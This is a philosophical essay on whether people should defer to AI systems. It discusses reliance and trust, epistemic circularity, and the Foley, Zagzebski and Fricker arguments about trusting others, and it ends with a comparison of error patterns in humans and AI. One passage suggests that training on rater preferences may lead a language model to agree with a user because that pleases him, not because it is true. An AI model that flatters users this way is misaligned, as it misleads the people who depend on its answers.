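# Whether humans should defer to AI systems whose cognitive faculties differ in kind

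## What does it mean to defer to an AI, and to trust one's own mind?

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, deference means accepting a claim because someone else holds it, without working out for oneself whether it is true. Patients defer to doctors, and nearly everyone defers to astronomers about the distance to the stars. People now defer to artificial intelligence (AI) systems too, as when a hospital acts on a program's reading of a scan or a tenant takes a chatbot's word for what a lease allows. Philosophers have several explanations of why taking another person's word can be reasonable. According to one, someone who trusts his own mind has to extend some trust to others whose minds work in a similar way. AI systems may not work in a similar way, and it is an open question whether that argument, or anything else, gives humans a reason to defer to them.

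### Two disagreements

Suppose a doctor sees a small shadow on a scan of a patient's lung and judges it to be an old scar. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels the same shadow a probable tumour. It gives a score but no explanation.

Suppose also that a reader works through an argument in ethics that a promise to someone who has since died binds nobody, and he finds it sound. He gives it to a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, and the reply is that the argument fails because the word "harm" changes meaning between the second premise and the conclusion. He rereads the argument and still finds it sound.

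A surgeon can remove the shadow and a laboratory can identify it, but nobody can check the promise in a comparable way.

In *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, Matheson (2017) says that one person defers to another about a claim when she comes to believe it merely because she discovers that the other believes it. So if the reader goes back to the premises, sees that the meaning of "harm" has shifted, and drops the argument for that reason, the model has helped him but he has not deferred to it. Philosophers dispute whether a classifier or a language model believes anything, so the definition needs a small change for AI. Someone defers to an AI when she accepts a claim merely because the system gives it as its answer.

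How much the doctor gives up by deferring depends on what she thought before. She defers weakly if she adopts the classifier's label when she had no firm opinion, either because she had not yet looked at the scan or because she had looked and could not decide. She defers strongly if she had firmly judged the shadow to be a scar and abandons that judgement because of the label. An argument showing that a system's answers have some value may be enough to justify weak deference but not nearly enough to justify strong deference.

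Believing an answer also differs from acting on it. Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, whose subject is testimony from members of marginalised groups, use "epistemic deference" for believing a claim out of trust in the person who testifies, and "actional deference" for responding to the testimony with appropriate action. The doctor can defer in action alone, ordering a biopsy while she still believes that the shadow is a scar, because a needless biopsy harms the patient much less than a missed tumour. Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, an overview of the philosophy of trust, explains why this is coherent. Whether an action is rational depends on how much the agent values the possible outcomes as well as on the evidence, but values play a much smaller part, if any, in whether a belief is justified. The harm of a missed tumour therefore justifies the biopsy, but it is not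 evidence that the shadow is a tumour. Unless the reader has a deathbed promise of his own to keep or break, he can do little with the model's reply beyond believing or not believing it.

### Reliance and trust

*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025), following the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, defines relying on something as acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. People rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and tides in this sense. They need not believe that the supposition is true, and what they rely on need not be aware of being relied on. A doctor who uses a classifier's label when deciding on treatment relies on the classifier, and nobody in the debate denies that she can.

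Trust is harder to define, because most philosophers think that trust between people is reliance plus something more, but disagree about what that is. In a stock example that Dormandy retells, Immanuel Kant left the house at such regular times that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. They relied on him, but they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had overslept. A patient would have reason to feel betrayed if her doctor invented a test result. On many accounts, the additional element is the trusted person's good will or a commitment that she has taken on.

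Ferrario describes two camps on whether anyone can trust an AI in this richer way. One holds that trust requires a partner with mental states and moral agency, which AI systems lack, so people can only rely on them. The other, which includes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, holds that people can trust AI and sets out the conditions under which a system deserves trust. Ferrario proposes treating trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees, rather than as a separate relation. A user's trust is high when she relies on a system appropriately and does little to monitor it, or is very confident that it is reliable. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, distinguishes interpersonal trust, such as a wife's trust in her husband, from object trust, such as a skydiver's trust in a parachute. He argues that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) is not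 even a candidate for interpersonal trust.

This dispute matters little for deference, because the only trust deference requires is relying on a source to give true answers. The doctor needs to know whether the label is likely to be right, and a thermometer can be likely to be right even though it can't betray anyone.

### Competence and sincerity

A hearer who takes a speaker at her word assumes that she is competent and sincere. Competence means that she tends to get questions of this sort right. Sincerity, on Pritchard's minimal account, means that she presents what she believes to be true. A speaker can have one quality without the other, so the hearer has to ask about each separately.

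Pritchard borrows from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey a case that separates reliance from trust without involving an ordinary lie. A schoolteacher is privately a creationist, but she teaches evolution well because that is her job. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons. Pritchard thinks a pupil who later found out what she believed would feel that she had betrayed his trust. He may be right about the feeling, but the example is more useful here for showing why the lessons were good despite her beliefs. The syllabus, and the biologists behind it, kept what she said in line with the facts.

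Pritchard argues that language models cannot meet the sincerity condition. They learn to mimic human thought from huge collections of human writing, he says, but they do not understand the sentences they produce, so they have no beliefs to present sincerely. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree about the understanding. Even if he is right, the reason for asking about sincerity still applies. People ask because something other than the truth, such as an informant's interests or her wish to please, may shape what she says, and the same can happen to the output of a machine with no beliefs. So with an AI, the question about sincerity becomes a question about what besides the truth has shaped the answer. If the people who rated a language model's answers during training preferred replies that agreed with them, the model may now agree with the reader about promises for that reason. The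 same is true of the classifier, to a lesser degree. Its designers may have set it to report "probable tumour" at quite low scores, so as to miss as few tumours as possible, and then the label reflects their judgment that a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, as well as what is on the scan.

### Faculties, and why nobody can vouch for their own

A faculty is a general capacity for forming beliefs or answers, such as perception, memory or inference. A faculty is reliable if most of what it yields is true. (Pritchard thinks that a high rate of success falls short of trustworthiness, since a parachute that opens 99 times in 100 may have a flaw that brings it to the edge of failure on every jump. Trustworthiness, for him, requires that the thing could not easily have failed.)

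Everyone relies on their faculties, even when checking whether those faculties are reliable. If the doctor has her eyes tested, she relies on the optician's eyes to carry out the test, on her ears to hear the result, and on her memory to retain it. The test can show that she sees as well as most people, but not that human perception gets the world right.

René Descartes ran into the difficulty in the seventeenth century. He wanted to show that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true. His argument relied on a God who would not deceive him, but he accepted the premises about God because he perceived them clearly and distinctly. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared such attempts to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him, since the man will say yes whether or not he is.

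Alston (1986) gave the problem its present name in *Epistemic Circularity*. An argument is epistemically circular when it supports the reliability of a source with premises from that same source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston's main example is a track-record argument for perception, in which someone collects a sample of perceptual beliefs, checks how many are true, and takes the proportion as a measure of how reliable perception is. The only way to check those beliefs is to use perception again. Nobody could claim to be entitled to the premises without already relying on the conclusion, even though the argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the conclusion is not among the premises.

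Alston did not think the argument's circularity ruins it. If a belief needs only a reliable source to be justified, and perception is in fact reliable, then the argument's premises are justified and they justify its conclusion. But he granted that a crystal-gazer could say the same of her crystal ball, so the argument cannot distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Other philosophers judge it more harshly. Jonathan Vogel imagines a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads without knowing whether it is accurate. She repeatedly notes the reading and, relying on it, how full the tank is. The two always match, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable. The gauge does work, but she has learned nothing about its reliability.

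A user who tests a language model by asking it to mark its own answers does much what Roxanne did. But Roxanne can put a dipstick in the tank, and the user can check the answers with his own eyes, memory and reasoning, at least where the subject allows it. He has no similar independent check on all his own faculties taken together.

Requiring him to establish that his faculties are reliable before he uses them does not help either. He would need some source to establish it, and by the same rule he would first have to establish that source's reliability, and so on until he came back to a source he had already used. The rule implies that nobody knows anything. Foley argues more generally, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, that no inquiry, however careful, can show that it is itself reliable without begging the question. He applies this to recent philosophers as well as to Descartes.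 Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson argued from theories about reference, truth and belief that people's beliefs could not be wrong on a large scale, but anyone persuaded by such an argument is trusting the reasoning that persuaded him. The argument that evolution equipped humans with reliable senses looks no better, since biologists arrived at the theory of evolution by observing and inferring.

Self-trust means relying on one's own faculties without a non-circular proof that they are reliable. Foley says any remotely normal life requires it.

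Trust in one's own faculties has limits, though. A defeater is information that cancels or weakens a reason to believe something. If the doctor learns that she misread four of the last ten shadows of this type, she has a defeater for today's reading. Looking at the scan again will not remove it, because she would be using the skill that is in doubt. Defeaters apply to other sources in the same way. She would have one for the classifier's reading if she learned that engineers developed the classifier on scans from a different make of machine. A person can trust her faculties without proof, but she must still stop trusting one of them on a subject when her other faculties give her evidence against it.

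### How three kinds of AI system come by their answers

AI systems reach their answers in quite different ways. The three that matter most here all use a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the outputs score better by some measure. The systems differ in what they learn from and in who or what scores their outputs.

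A game engine that learns chess or Go by self-play starts with the rules and a neural network with random weights, and plays against itself. For any position, the network estimates who will win and lists promising moves, and a search program uses both to look ahead along many continuations before it picks a move. The rules settle who won each game beyond doubt, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the network's estimates come closer to the actual result and its suggested moves come closer to those the search favored. Over millions of games, this can produce play stronger than any human's without using any human games.

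To train the classifier in the doctor's case, people collect thousands of scans and label each one "tumour" or "no tumour". The label may come from a later biopsy or only from another doctor's opinion. The network takes in a scan as a grid of brightness values and returns a score for each label. When the scores disagree with the label, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights. Engineers then test the network on scans that weren't used in training. Nobody tells the network what a tumour is or where to look. It learns whatever patterns in the pixels correlate with the labels, and these may not be what a doctor would look at. If the labels were other doctors' opinions, the network has also learned from those doctors' mistakes.

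A language model is trained in two main stages. In the first, the network processes a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. To do this well, it has to pick up grammar, many facts, and the ways in which people argue. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another network that imitates such raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a calculation reaches the right number. Pritchard's description of these systems as mimics fits the first stage better than the second, in which an answer can score well without resembling anything a person wrote. But the reader's question about promises has no automatic check, so whatever competence the model has there must come from what people have written about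 ethics, what raters liked, or skills it learned on other subjects that happen to carry over.

### The question

Foley recounts that many philosophers of the early twentieth century thought careful introspection could assure a person that his own beliefs were mostly true, and that he should rely on other people only so far as he had good evidence of their reliability. Without that assurance, the double standard is harder to defend. Foley, and later the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, argue that a person who trusts his own mind without proof is committed to some trust in other people's. The doctor can say that a colleague sees with eyes like hers, learned as she did, and reasons about shadows more or less as she does. It is much less clear what she can say about the classifier, or what the reader can say about the language model. If self-trust supports trust in other people because they are like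 us, what supports trust in a source that is not like us?

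## Why would trusting yourself commit you to trusting other people?

Suppose a woman finds a list of beliefs and knows nothing about the person who holds them. Foley uses a similar case and calls the person "Anonymous". One of the beliefs is that the ferry to a certain island does not run in November. She has no opinion about the ferry, and for all she knows, Anonymous could be the harbourmaster or someone who has never seen the sea. Does the mere fact that Anonymous believes this give her any reason to believe it?

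Sincerity does not come into the case, because the list records what Anonymous really believes. The woman has only competence to wonder about.

In *Self-Trust and the Authority of Others*, the online edition of a chapter from his 2001 book, Foley (2009) distinguishes three positions on when to believe what someone else believes. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, uses the same labels but rejects his conclusion. An epistemic egotist never takes anyone else's word for anything. An epistemic egoist does so only when she has evidence that the other person is reliable on the matter, so she would leave the ferry question open until she learned something about Anonymous. Foley is an epistemic universalist, which means he treats anyone's belief as a reason to share it, as long as he has no defeater.

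Egotism is hard even to state coherently. Fricker points out that an egotist cannot credit other people with knowledge, because "Anonymous knows that the ferry does not run" implies that the ferry does not run. The real dispute is between the egoist and the universalist, who both accept that people often learn from each other but disagree about what the woman with the list should do when she has no information about Anonymous.

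### The argument from self-trust

The egoist relies on her own eyes, memory and reasoning without proof. Foley asks why she then demands credentials from everyone else. His argument, the argument from self-trust, runs as follows:

1. A person trusts her own faculties, and the opinions they have given her, without a non-circular proof that they are reliable.
2. Other people shaped most of her opinions, so she would not be reliable unless they were.
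3. Other people have intellectual equipment broadly like hers, and they use it in an environment broadly like hers.
4. If she believes either of these things about other people, it is inconsistent for her to trust herself and give them no trust.
5. So she must give other people's opinions some trust, unless she has a defeater.

Steps 2 and 3 support the conclusion separately, and it is worth keeping them apart because they fail in different ways.

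Step 2 is about upbringing. Children take over beliefs from parents, siblings and teachers long before they can examine them, and those beliefs shape the ones they form later. If those people were mostly wrong, the child has probably grown up mostly wrong too. So it seems inconsistent to trust your own opinions while giving no credit to the people you got them from. Foley extends the point to your contemporaries, since they learned most of what they believe from the same sources.

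Step 3 is the shared-faculty premise. Foley holds that people across times and cultures have much the same intellectual equipment, and he writes that "these commonalities pressure us, on threat of inconsistency, to trust one another." Suppose a cook has two untested kitchen scales from the same production line. If he believes whatever one of them reads and ignores the other, he owes some explanation for treating them differently.

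Other philosophers have made similar arguments. Fricker counts Keith Lehrer's *Self-Trust* (1997) among the works that derive trust in others from trust in oneself. Lehrer begins with a person who accepts that she is worthy of her own trust. Allan Gibbard argues in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that a person who trusts her own judgments about how to act and feel, knowing that other people influenced them, already grants that influence some authority. He thinks it would be hard for her to grant it to everyone who influenced her in the past but refuse it to everyone who might influence her now. His argument is closer to the step about upbringing than to the shared-faculty premise.

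### How much Foley claims

Foley's conclusion is weaker than the name "universalism" suggests, because the argument depends on what a person has found out about the world. If she had found herself alone, or among creatures whose minds worked quite differently from hers, steps 2 and 3 would have been false and she would have had no reason to trust anyone else. Fricker adds that the pressure to trust others comes from a person's beliefs about them rather than from the facts. Someone who had never learned that others think much as she does could ignore them without being inconsistent.

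Foley also claims only a presumption of trust, meaning that another person's opinion gives us some reason to believe it even when we know nothing special about the source. Further information can defeat that presumption. If the woman with the list learns that Anonymous compiled it while delirious, she no longer has this reason to believe what it says about the ferry. It also matters whether the list conflicts with her own opinion, a kind of case Foley treats separately.

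A third limit is that the presumption covers only minds similar to one's own. People differ a great deal in intelligence, education and outlook, so a critic might say that step 3 is false. Foley answers that these differences are small compared with those between people and ants, whales or bats. This is a fair answer, but it makes the presumption depend on the resemblance between human minds, and so gives nobody a reason to trust a bat's view. Fricker observes that the argument supports trust in normal members of one's own species or community, although the name "universalism" suggests trust in any thinker.

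Fricker takes Foley to mean that, where the presumption applies, someone else's undefeated belief is enough for outright belief, though she notes that some of what he writes fits the weaker claim that it is only some evidence. Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) defends only the weaker claim. On her view, the fact that someone holds a belief always gives others a reason to hold it, but that reason may be easy to defeat.

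The two readings differ considerably. Suppose that strangers correctly answer 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions like the one about the ferry. On the weaker reading, a woman who started at 50 per cent, with no view either way, should move to 60 when she learns what Anonymous believes. That gives her some reason to think there is no ferry in November, but not enough to plan a trip around. On the stronger reading, she could simply believe that there is no ferry then.

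### An objection to the step about upbringing

Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, accepts Foley's conclusion but doubts that upbringing supports it. Even if a reliable person got 90 per cent of her beliefs from a certain group of people, it does not follow that any particular member of the group is reliable. Nor does it follow that the group as a whole is reliable, unless its members passed on most of what they believe. They may have passed on only their better beliefs.

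Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten teachers each hold a thousand beliefs, half of them true, and each teaches a hundred, of which 95 are true. The beliefs their pupil learns from them are 95 per cent true, although only half of the teachers' own beliefs are. The creationist schoolteacher in Lackey's example is an extreme case, since she teaches the truth about evolution but believes something false about it.

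Foley could reply that, even given the objection, the teachers' *teaching* was quite likely reliable, and that this may be what matters to someone deciding whether to take a person's word. But the argument was supposed to concern what people believe, since that is all the woman knows about Anonymous, and nobody has filtered the list for her as a syllabus filters a lesson.

The premise about shared upbringing also covers fewer people than the premise about shared faculties. Fricker says it supports trusting people who wear one's old school tie, but not just anyone at the bus stop. Foley could answer that nearly everyone at the bus stop had teachers who drew on a common stock of knowledge. He would be right about reading, arithmetic and the shape of the earth, but a shared upbringing gives less reason to trust a stranger on subjects further from that common stock. Where the upbringing was the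 same, the stranger's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Zagzebski notes that a million people who all got a belief from one person may give no more reason to hold it than that one person does.

### Zagzebski's version

Zagzebski rests her argument on shared faculties. She starts with the desire for truth, meaning only the wish to figure out what the world is like, and the belief, which nearly everyone has, that this desire can be satisfied. Nobody has non-circular support for that belief, so anyone who keeps it has to trust their own faculties. Zagzebski describes this self-trust as having the confidence one would have if one had such support. It involves both assuming that one's faculties are reliable and relying on them.

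Using your cognitive faculties shows you that other people have them too. Zagzebski says in *Epistemic Authority* (2012, quoted by Fricker) that consistency requires a presumption in favour of others "who share my faculties", whom she takes to be virtually all other human beings.

Zagzebski acknowledges that a person can consistently assume that two sources are equally reliable and rely on only one of them. Someone may rely on herself because she has to, and accept that her neighbour is just as reliable without ever asking him anything. But Zagzebski thinks this is a kind of selfishness. Such a person must value her own faculties more than the truth, since she gives up a vast supply of truths merely because they would come through someone else.

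Most egoists would reply that they do care about truth and only want evidence before they trust. Zagzebski answers that an egoist who uses her own powers will find that some people are reliable about some things, just as she finds that grass will grow. It is then permissible for her to believe them. If she refuses, she needs a reason, and in many cases she won't find one using her own powers, so she ought to believe them.

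An egoist can accept everything up to this point, because the trust so far rests on evidence. Only the final stage goes beyond egoism. A person who cares about truth trusts herself when she is conscientious, which *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) defines as using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. She has to trust herself in this way before she has evidence that conscientiousness leads to the truth, because she needs that trust to collect and assess the evidence. If she then sees someone with similar abilities being just as conscientious in similar circumstances, she has no basis for requiring evidence before she trusts him when she required none before trusting herself.

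Anonymous would gain little from this last stage, because the woman with the list does not know how carefully Anonymous thinks. On Zagzebski's account, conscientiousness makes the reason stronger, and a belief that comes with no information about its holder has only the weak presumption behind it. Charity Anderson objected that most people are not conscientious most of the time, so the argument will rarely change what anyone believes. Zagzebski takes no stand on how often a universalist and an egoist would reach different beliefs. She says they differ in their attitude toward other people: the universalist's is "Innocent until proven guilty", and the egoist's is "Demonstrate your innocence". That answer defends universalism as an outlook, but it concedes much of Anderson's point about particular beliefs.

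Benton's *Believing on Authority* raises a different objection. Zagzebski defines being rational as doing a better job of what people do naturally, and people naturally prefer their own judgment, so by her definition that preference might be rational. I think the definition is a weak point, but she does not need it here. Someone who wants the truth, takes a source to be reliable and ignores it is failing by their own standard, whatever "rational" means. This argument would not persuade someone who wants something besides the truth, such as the satisfaction of working things out for themselves, which nobody thinks is an irrational thing to want from a crossword.

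### Fricker's five principles

Fricker asks what principle could lead someone from trusting herself to trusting others, and she tries five "bridging principles", BP1 to BP5. The first four start from a person who believes her own faculties are reliable.

According to BP1, if a person's faculties are reliable, then so are those of anyone sufficiently similar to her in the respects that matter for reliability. Fricker finds this compelling without any investigation, but it is compelling because it commits people to so little that it is true even for someone alone on an island. If the similarity that matters is just having reliable faculties, BP1 just means that reliable people are reliable, and the comparison with oneself adds nothing.

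BP2 is the more specific principle that if certain features of a person explain why she is reliable, then anyone else with those features is very probably reliable too, and she may or should treat that person's beliefs as credible. This is nearly as compelling as BP1, since it assumes only that what explains reliability in one case will explain it in others. It can also support trusting a particular person. In Fricker's example, someone who was well taught in science at school infers that another former pupil can be trusted about chemistry. But BP2 gives her no reason to trust anyone until she has found out that she is good at chemistry, that the school is the reason, and that the other woman went there.

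Foley seems to use his shared-faculty premise to supply the facts. He argues that people are reliable because of their basic human equipment, which everyone has, so everyone is reliable. Fricker accepts that all normal humans have similar equipment, but she says their reliability depends on how they have trained it and how they use it.

The doctor with the scan may have a patient whose eyes, memory and powers of reasoning are as good as hers. That doesn't make him any good at telling a scar from a tumour, because her skill with scans comes from years of training. She needs her eyes to read a scan, but they don't explain why she gets right what he gets wrong. BP2 therefore gives her a reason to trust a colleague who had the same training, but no reason to trust the patient.

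Fricker concedes that the cognitive equipment that normal adults share makes them reliable about what is plainly in front of them, and about platitudes such as that there are other people. But nobody needs to ask a stranger about those things, and people seldom say them. People tend to tell each other more surprising things, such as what happened at an important meeting or which laptop is the best value on a small budget, and how reliable they are about these depends on their carefulness, good judgment and special knowledge.

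Foley and Zagzebski's best reply is to keep to the weak presumption that another person's opinion gives us some reason to share it. Fricker is objecting to the stronger claim that an undefeated opinion justifies full belief. A stranger has the same kind of eyes and capacity for inference as we do, which is clearly not enough to justify fully believing their opinion about laptops. But these shared faculties may make that opinion better than a guess, and if so, it gives us some reason to believe it.

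Even the trust you extend to people because they reason like you has to be judged subject by subject. Foley himself discusses studies in which people regularly commit certain fallacies of inference. If a question invites one of those fallacies, you have reason to expect a stranger who reasons as other people do to make the same mistake.

Another difficulty with the reply is that finding out whether strangers do better than chance about laptops takes evidence about strangers, which is just what an egoist asks for. Fricker thinks people normally come to trust each other through this kind of evidence, and seldom by comparing others with themselves. A patient can know that her doctor went to an excellent medical school without having any medical competence herself. People expect someone who has lived in Australia to know about its weather and roads, whether or not they know anything about Australia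 themselves. Fricker's own rule is that one should defer weakly when one has grounds to think the other person is expert on the topic, and strongly when one has grounds to think he is more expert than oneself.

If the next two principles were true, none of this investigation would be needed. According to BP3, if a person is reliable, so is any other normal member of her species. BP4 extends this to any other rational thinker and agent. Unlike BP1 and BP2, both specify whom to trust. But Fricker denies that either is a necessary truth knowable without empirical evidence. She allows that any thinker must have some minimal aptitude for simple perceptual beliefs, at least in favourable surroundings, but this falls far short of general reliability.

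Foley does not need to defend BP3 or BP4, because he always presented his conclusion as contingent. A philosopher who wants a presumption in favour of trusting every rational speaker would do better to argue for it without relying on self-trust. Davidson does this in his work on interpretation, and Tyler Burge does it with his principle that one may accept what others appear to assert.

### The rotten bridge

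BP5 drops the assumption that the person believes she is reliable. Under BP5, if she trusts her own faculties, she should trust anyone else's that are relevantly similar. Of the five, it comes closest to Foley and Zagzebski's argument from self-trust, because they begin with trust that isn't based on proof.

BP5 assumes that one should treat like cases alike even when unsure how to treat any of them. Fricker illustrates this with a teacher who catches several children stealing from the stationery cupboard. He is unsure whether the theft deserves punishment, but if he punishes one child, fairness requires him to punish the others. Similarly, if a person relies on her own faculties while unsure whether human faculties are reliable, she would have to rely on other people's too.

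Fricker objects that BP5 depends on empirical facts as much as BP1 does, since a person still has to find out who resembles her and in what respects. Fricker also objects that an egotist could accept BP5 and still insist that nobody she has met is her equal. In most cases that would be preposterous, but because of what we know about people rather than because of BP5.

Her more serious complaint is that BP5 is not compelling even when the similarity is beyond doubt. Suppose a man fleeing a predator comes to a ravine, and the only way across is a rotten-looking bridge. He has no evidence that it will hold, but he has to rely on it, and he gets across. Later, with nothing chasing him, he refuses to cross another bridge that looks just as rotten. He has treated like cases differently without being inconsistent. A person's reliance on her own faculties resembles the first crossing, because she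 cannot form beliefs without them. She can refuse to rely on other people, so the necessity that excuses her self-trust does not oblige her to trust them.

As an objection to BP5 I find this decisive, but the universalist has three things to say about how far it reaches.

The man on the bridge thinks it may well collapse but that he has no better option. Hardly anyone regards her own memory that way. For Zagzebski, self-trust includes assuming that one's faculties are reliable, so a person who trusts herself is more like a man who has come to think the bridge is solid. If he knows that the same builders put up the second bridge in the same year with the same timber, he does owe an explanation for calling it unsafe.

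Fricker replies that someone can rely on her faculties without believing that they are reliable. She may never have considered the question, or may have considered it and suspended judgment. This position is possible but hard to hold, because a person who believes thousands of things from memory can hardly say that she has no idea whether her memories are mostly true. Roxanne had learned nothing about the accuracy of her fuel gauge, but as long as she believed every reading, she was committed to thinking it accurate, and the argument from self-trust is about what people are committed to. Still, this helps the universalist less than he might hope. Once a person believes that she is reliable, BP2 applies to her, and she has to say what makes her reliable and who else has that quality.

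The universalist can also question whether trust in others is optional. A child can't choose whether to learn from her parents any more than she can choose whether to use her eyes, and by the time she could refuse, she would be judging them mostly by what they had taught her. Fricker grants that everyone goes through a period of uncritical trust, and that nobody can later justify trusting other people entirely from scratch. But she points out that adults can suspend that trust, both on particular occasions and in whole kinds of situation. She cites experiments described by the psychologist Paul Harris, in which quite young children reject what an authoritative adult tells them when it conflicts with what they can see. No one can stop using perception, memory and reasoning all at once, so trusting yourself still differs from trusting others, though by less than the story of the bridges suggests.

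Finally, the universalist may deny that self-trust is a last resort. Zagzebski holds that it is more basic than reasons, because without it people have no grounds for thinking that what they call a reason indicates the truth. If she is right, it is misleading to describe self-trust as reliance for which reasons are missing. But to extend this trust to other people, she still needs the claim that they are similar to oneself, and one must have discovered that similarity.

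### Respect for other people

Fricker suspects that something other than consistency makes BP5 attractive. Nobody minds if someone accepts chocolate on some days and declines it on others for no reason, even though this treats like cases differently. People mind in the case of the schoolchildren because the teacher owes them fair treatment. So perhaps the thought behind universalism is that people owe each other a kind of respect, which includes believing what others believe unless there is a reason not to.

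She develops this into what she considers the best case for universalism. On this argument, experience shows that other humans have faculties that can produce knowledge, and knowing this obliges us to give them the benefit of the doubt, as a court must give it to a defendant. Fricker rejects the argument because a reason to believe something has to bear on whether it is true. Disbelieving Anonymous may be disrespectful, but that isn't evidence about the ferry, just as the harm of missing a tumour isn't evidence about the shadow. We can respect people without believing them, by listening, taking their credentials seriously and being ready to reconsider.

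Fricker wonders whether Zagzebski has this mixture of evidence and respect in mind, and the phrase "Innocent until proven guilty" might suggest that she does. But Zagzebski argues that the egoist who cares about truth neglects a means to it, and that argument, whatever its faults, does not depend on what the egoist owes anyone.

### Relying on someone else's intuitions

Ralph Wedgwood raises a different objection to the argument. Writing about moral disagreement, he claims that it is rational to have a special, fundamental trust in your own intuitions, and that it is not even possible to have the same trust in other people's. If it seems to you that a promise to the dead binds nobody, you can come to believe it directly on that basis. You cannot respond to a friend's contrary intuition in the same way, because you first have to learn that she has it and then decide how much weight to give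 it. If you cannot trust others in the way you trust yourself, it is hard to see how consistency could require you to.

Wedgwood is right that a person reaches her own intuitions and other people's by different routes, but this does not settle how much weight each intuition deserves. Someone can read the thermometer on her own wall but has to phone her sister to learn the reading on the one in her sister's garden. The call adds a step where something could go wrong, but it does not make the sister's thermometer less accurate. Foley and Zagzebski can accept the difference in routes. They need her to give other people's intuitions some weight, and she can do that with indirect evidence.

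The special position of a person's own faculties also gives her no reason to rank them above other people's. She may rely on them without evidence because she cannot form beliefs without them, and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. But this permission is not evidence that her faculties are reliable, let alone more reliable than someone else's.

Karl Schafer tries to supply that last step by comparing two lists. The first contains answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, each 95 per cent likely to be right. The second answers the same questions and agrees with the first on 95 of them, but we know nothing else about it. Schafer concludes that the second list is less reliable, and by analogy that someone with no special information about another person should consider that person somewhat less reliable than herself.

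Schafer's arithmetic favours the first list. If each answer on the first list has a 95 per cent chance of being right, whether or not the second list agrees, we should expect 95 right answers on the first list and about 90.5 on the second (95 per cent of the 95 answers they share, plus 5 per cent of the other 5). One reply is that the second list might be perfect, since the first should contain about five errors and the five disagreements might be exactly those, but this possibility doesn't refute Schafer.

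The problem is the figure he starts with. If we know only that the two lists disagree five times, and have no prior reason to rate either above the other, the disagreements count equally against both. The woman holding the list of Anonymous's beliefs could write out a list of her own, but nobody has told her that hers are 95 per cent likely to be right.

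## How different are the faculties of AI systems from ours?

Foley thought that people differ little from one another compared with how much they differ from ants, whales or bats. Where an AI system would fall on that scale depends on which differences count, such as those in method or in conclusions. A calculator and a bookkeeper reach the same total by different methods, while two doctors with the same training may read a scan in much the same way and still disagree about it.

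Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, distinguish two ways an intelligence can be familiar to us. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. A finer division is more useful here, because we may learn little about one aspect of a faculty from evidence about another. An AI's faculties can differ from a person's in five respects: their inputs, how they learned, the mistakes they make, how they represent things internally, and how the reasons given for an answer relate to the process that produced it.

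Two faculties differ in degree when both do the same thing but one does it better, as a student's reading of scans differs from a consultant's. They differ in kind when they use different information or different steps to reach their answers. One sign of a difference in kind is that knowing which questions are hard for one faculty does little to help you predict which will be hard for the other.

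### Inputs and learning

A doctor reading a scan also knows that the patient smokes and can call up last year's scan, while a classifier has only this scan's brightness values. People and machines may also use different parts of the same picture. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares people's descriptions of pictures with those from ten years of vision-language models, which are programs that describe pictures in words. For the newest generation, only one type of error still made a significant difference, and that error suggests that the models sometimes rely on different regions of a picture than people do.

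A language model receives text as a series of numbered pieces, each a word or part of a word, so it does not see the letters. This helps explain why a chatbot could discuss an ethics paper and then miscount the letters in its title. Training can partly fill such gaps. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on research into a model called Claude, says that language models learn to count the characters in a line of text because this helps them predict where the line will end. It also says that the model lacks a body and a lasting memory of events, and it is not obvious that more text would supply either.

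Language models also learn from far more words than people do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million by the age of twenty, while developers train large language models on trillions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider even an octopus more like us than a language model is. They argue that evolution shaped every animal mind to find food, find mates and get around, whereas an AI system has no such history and takes its goals from its makers.

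Unlike an octopus, a language model learns mainly from human writing, and people write about what they have seen, done and argued over. The model learns in a way that is foreign to us, but most of what it learns comes from us. A self-play game engine lacks even that connection, because it learns by playing against itself.

### Mistakes on the same pictures

Suppose a doctor, her colleague and a classifier all read the same 100 scans, and each gets 80 right. The equal scores leave it open whether they went wrong on the same 20. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to find out. It starts from the share of cases on which two readers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If the readers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other,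 the expected agreement is

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For two readers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means that the two readers are always right together and wrong together. At 0 they overlap no more than chance would have it, and below 0 they overlap less. With invented numbers:

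| Of 100 scans | Doctor and colleague | Doctor and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 65 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 15 |
| Only the other right | 10 | 15 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.70 |
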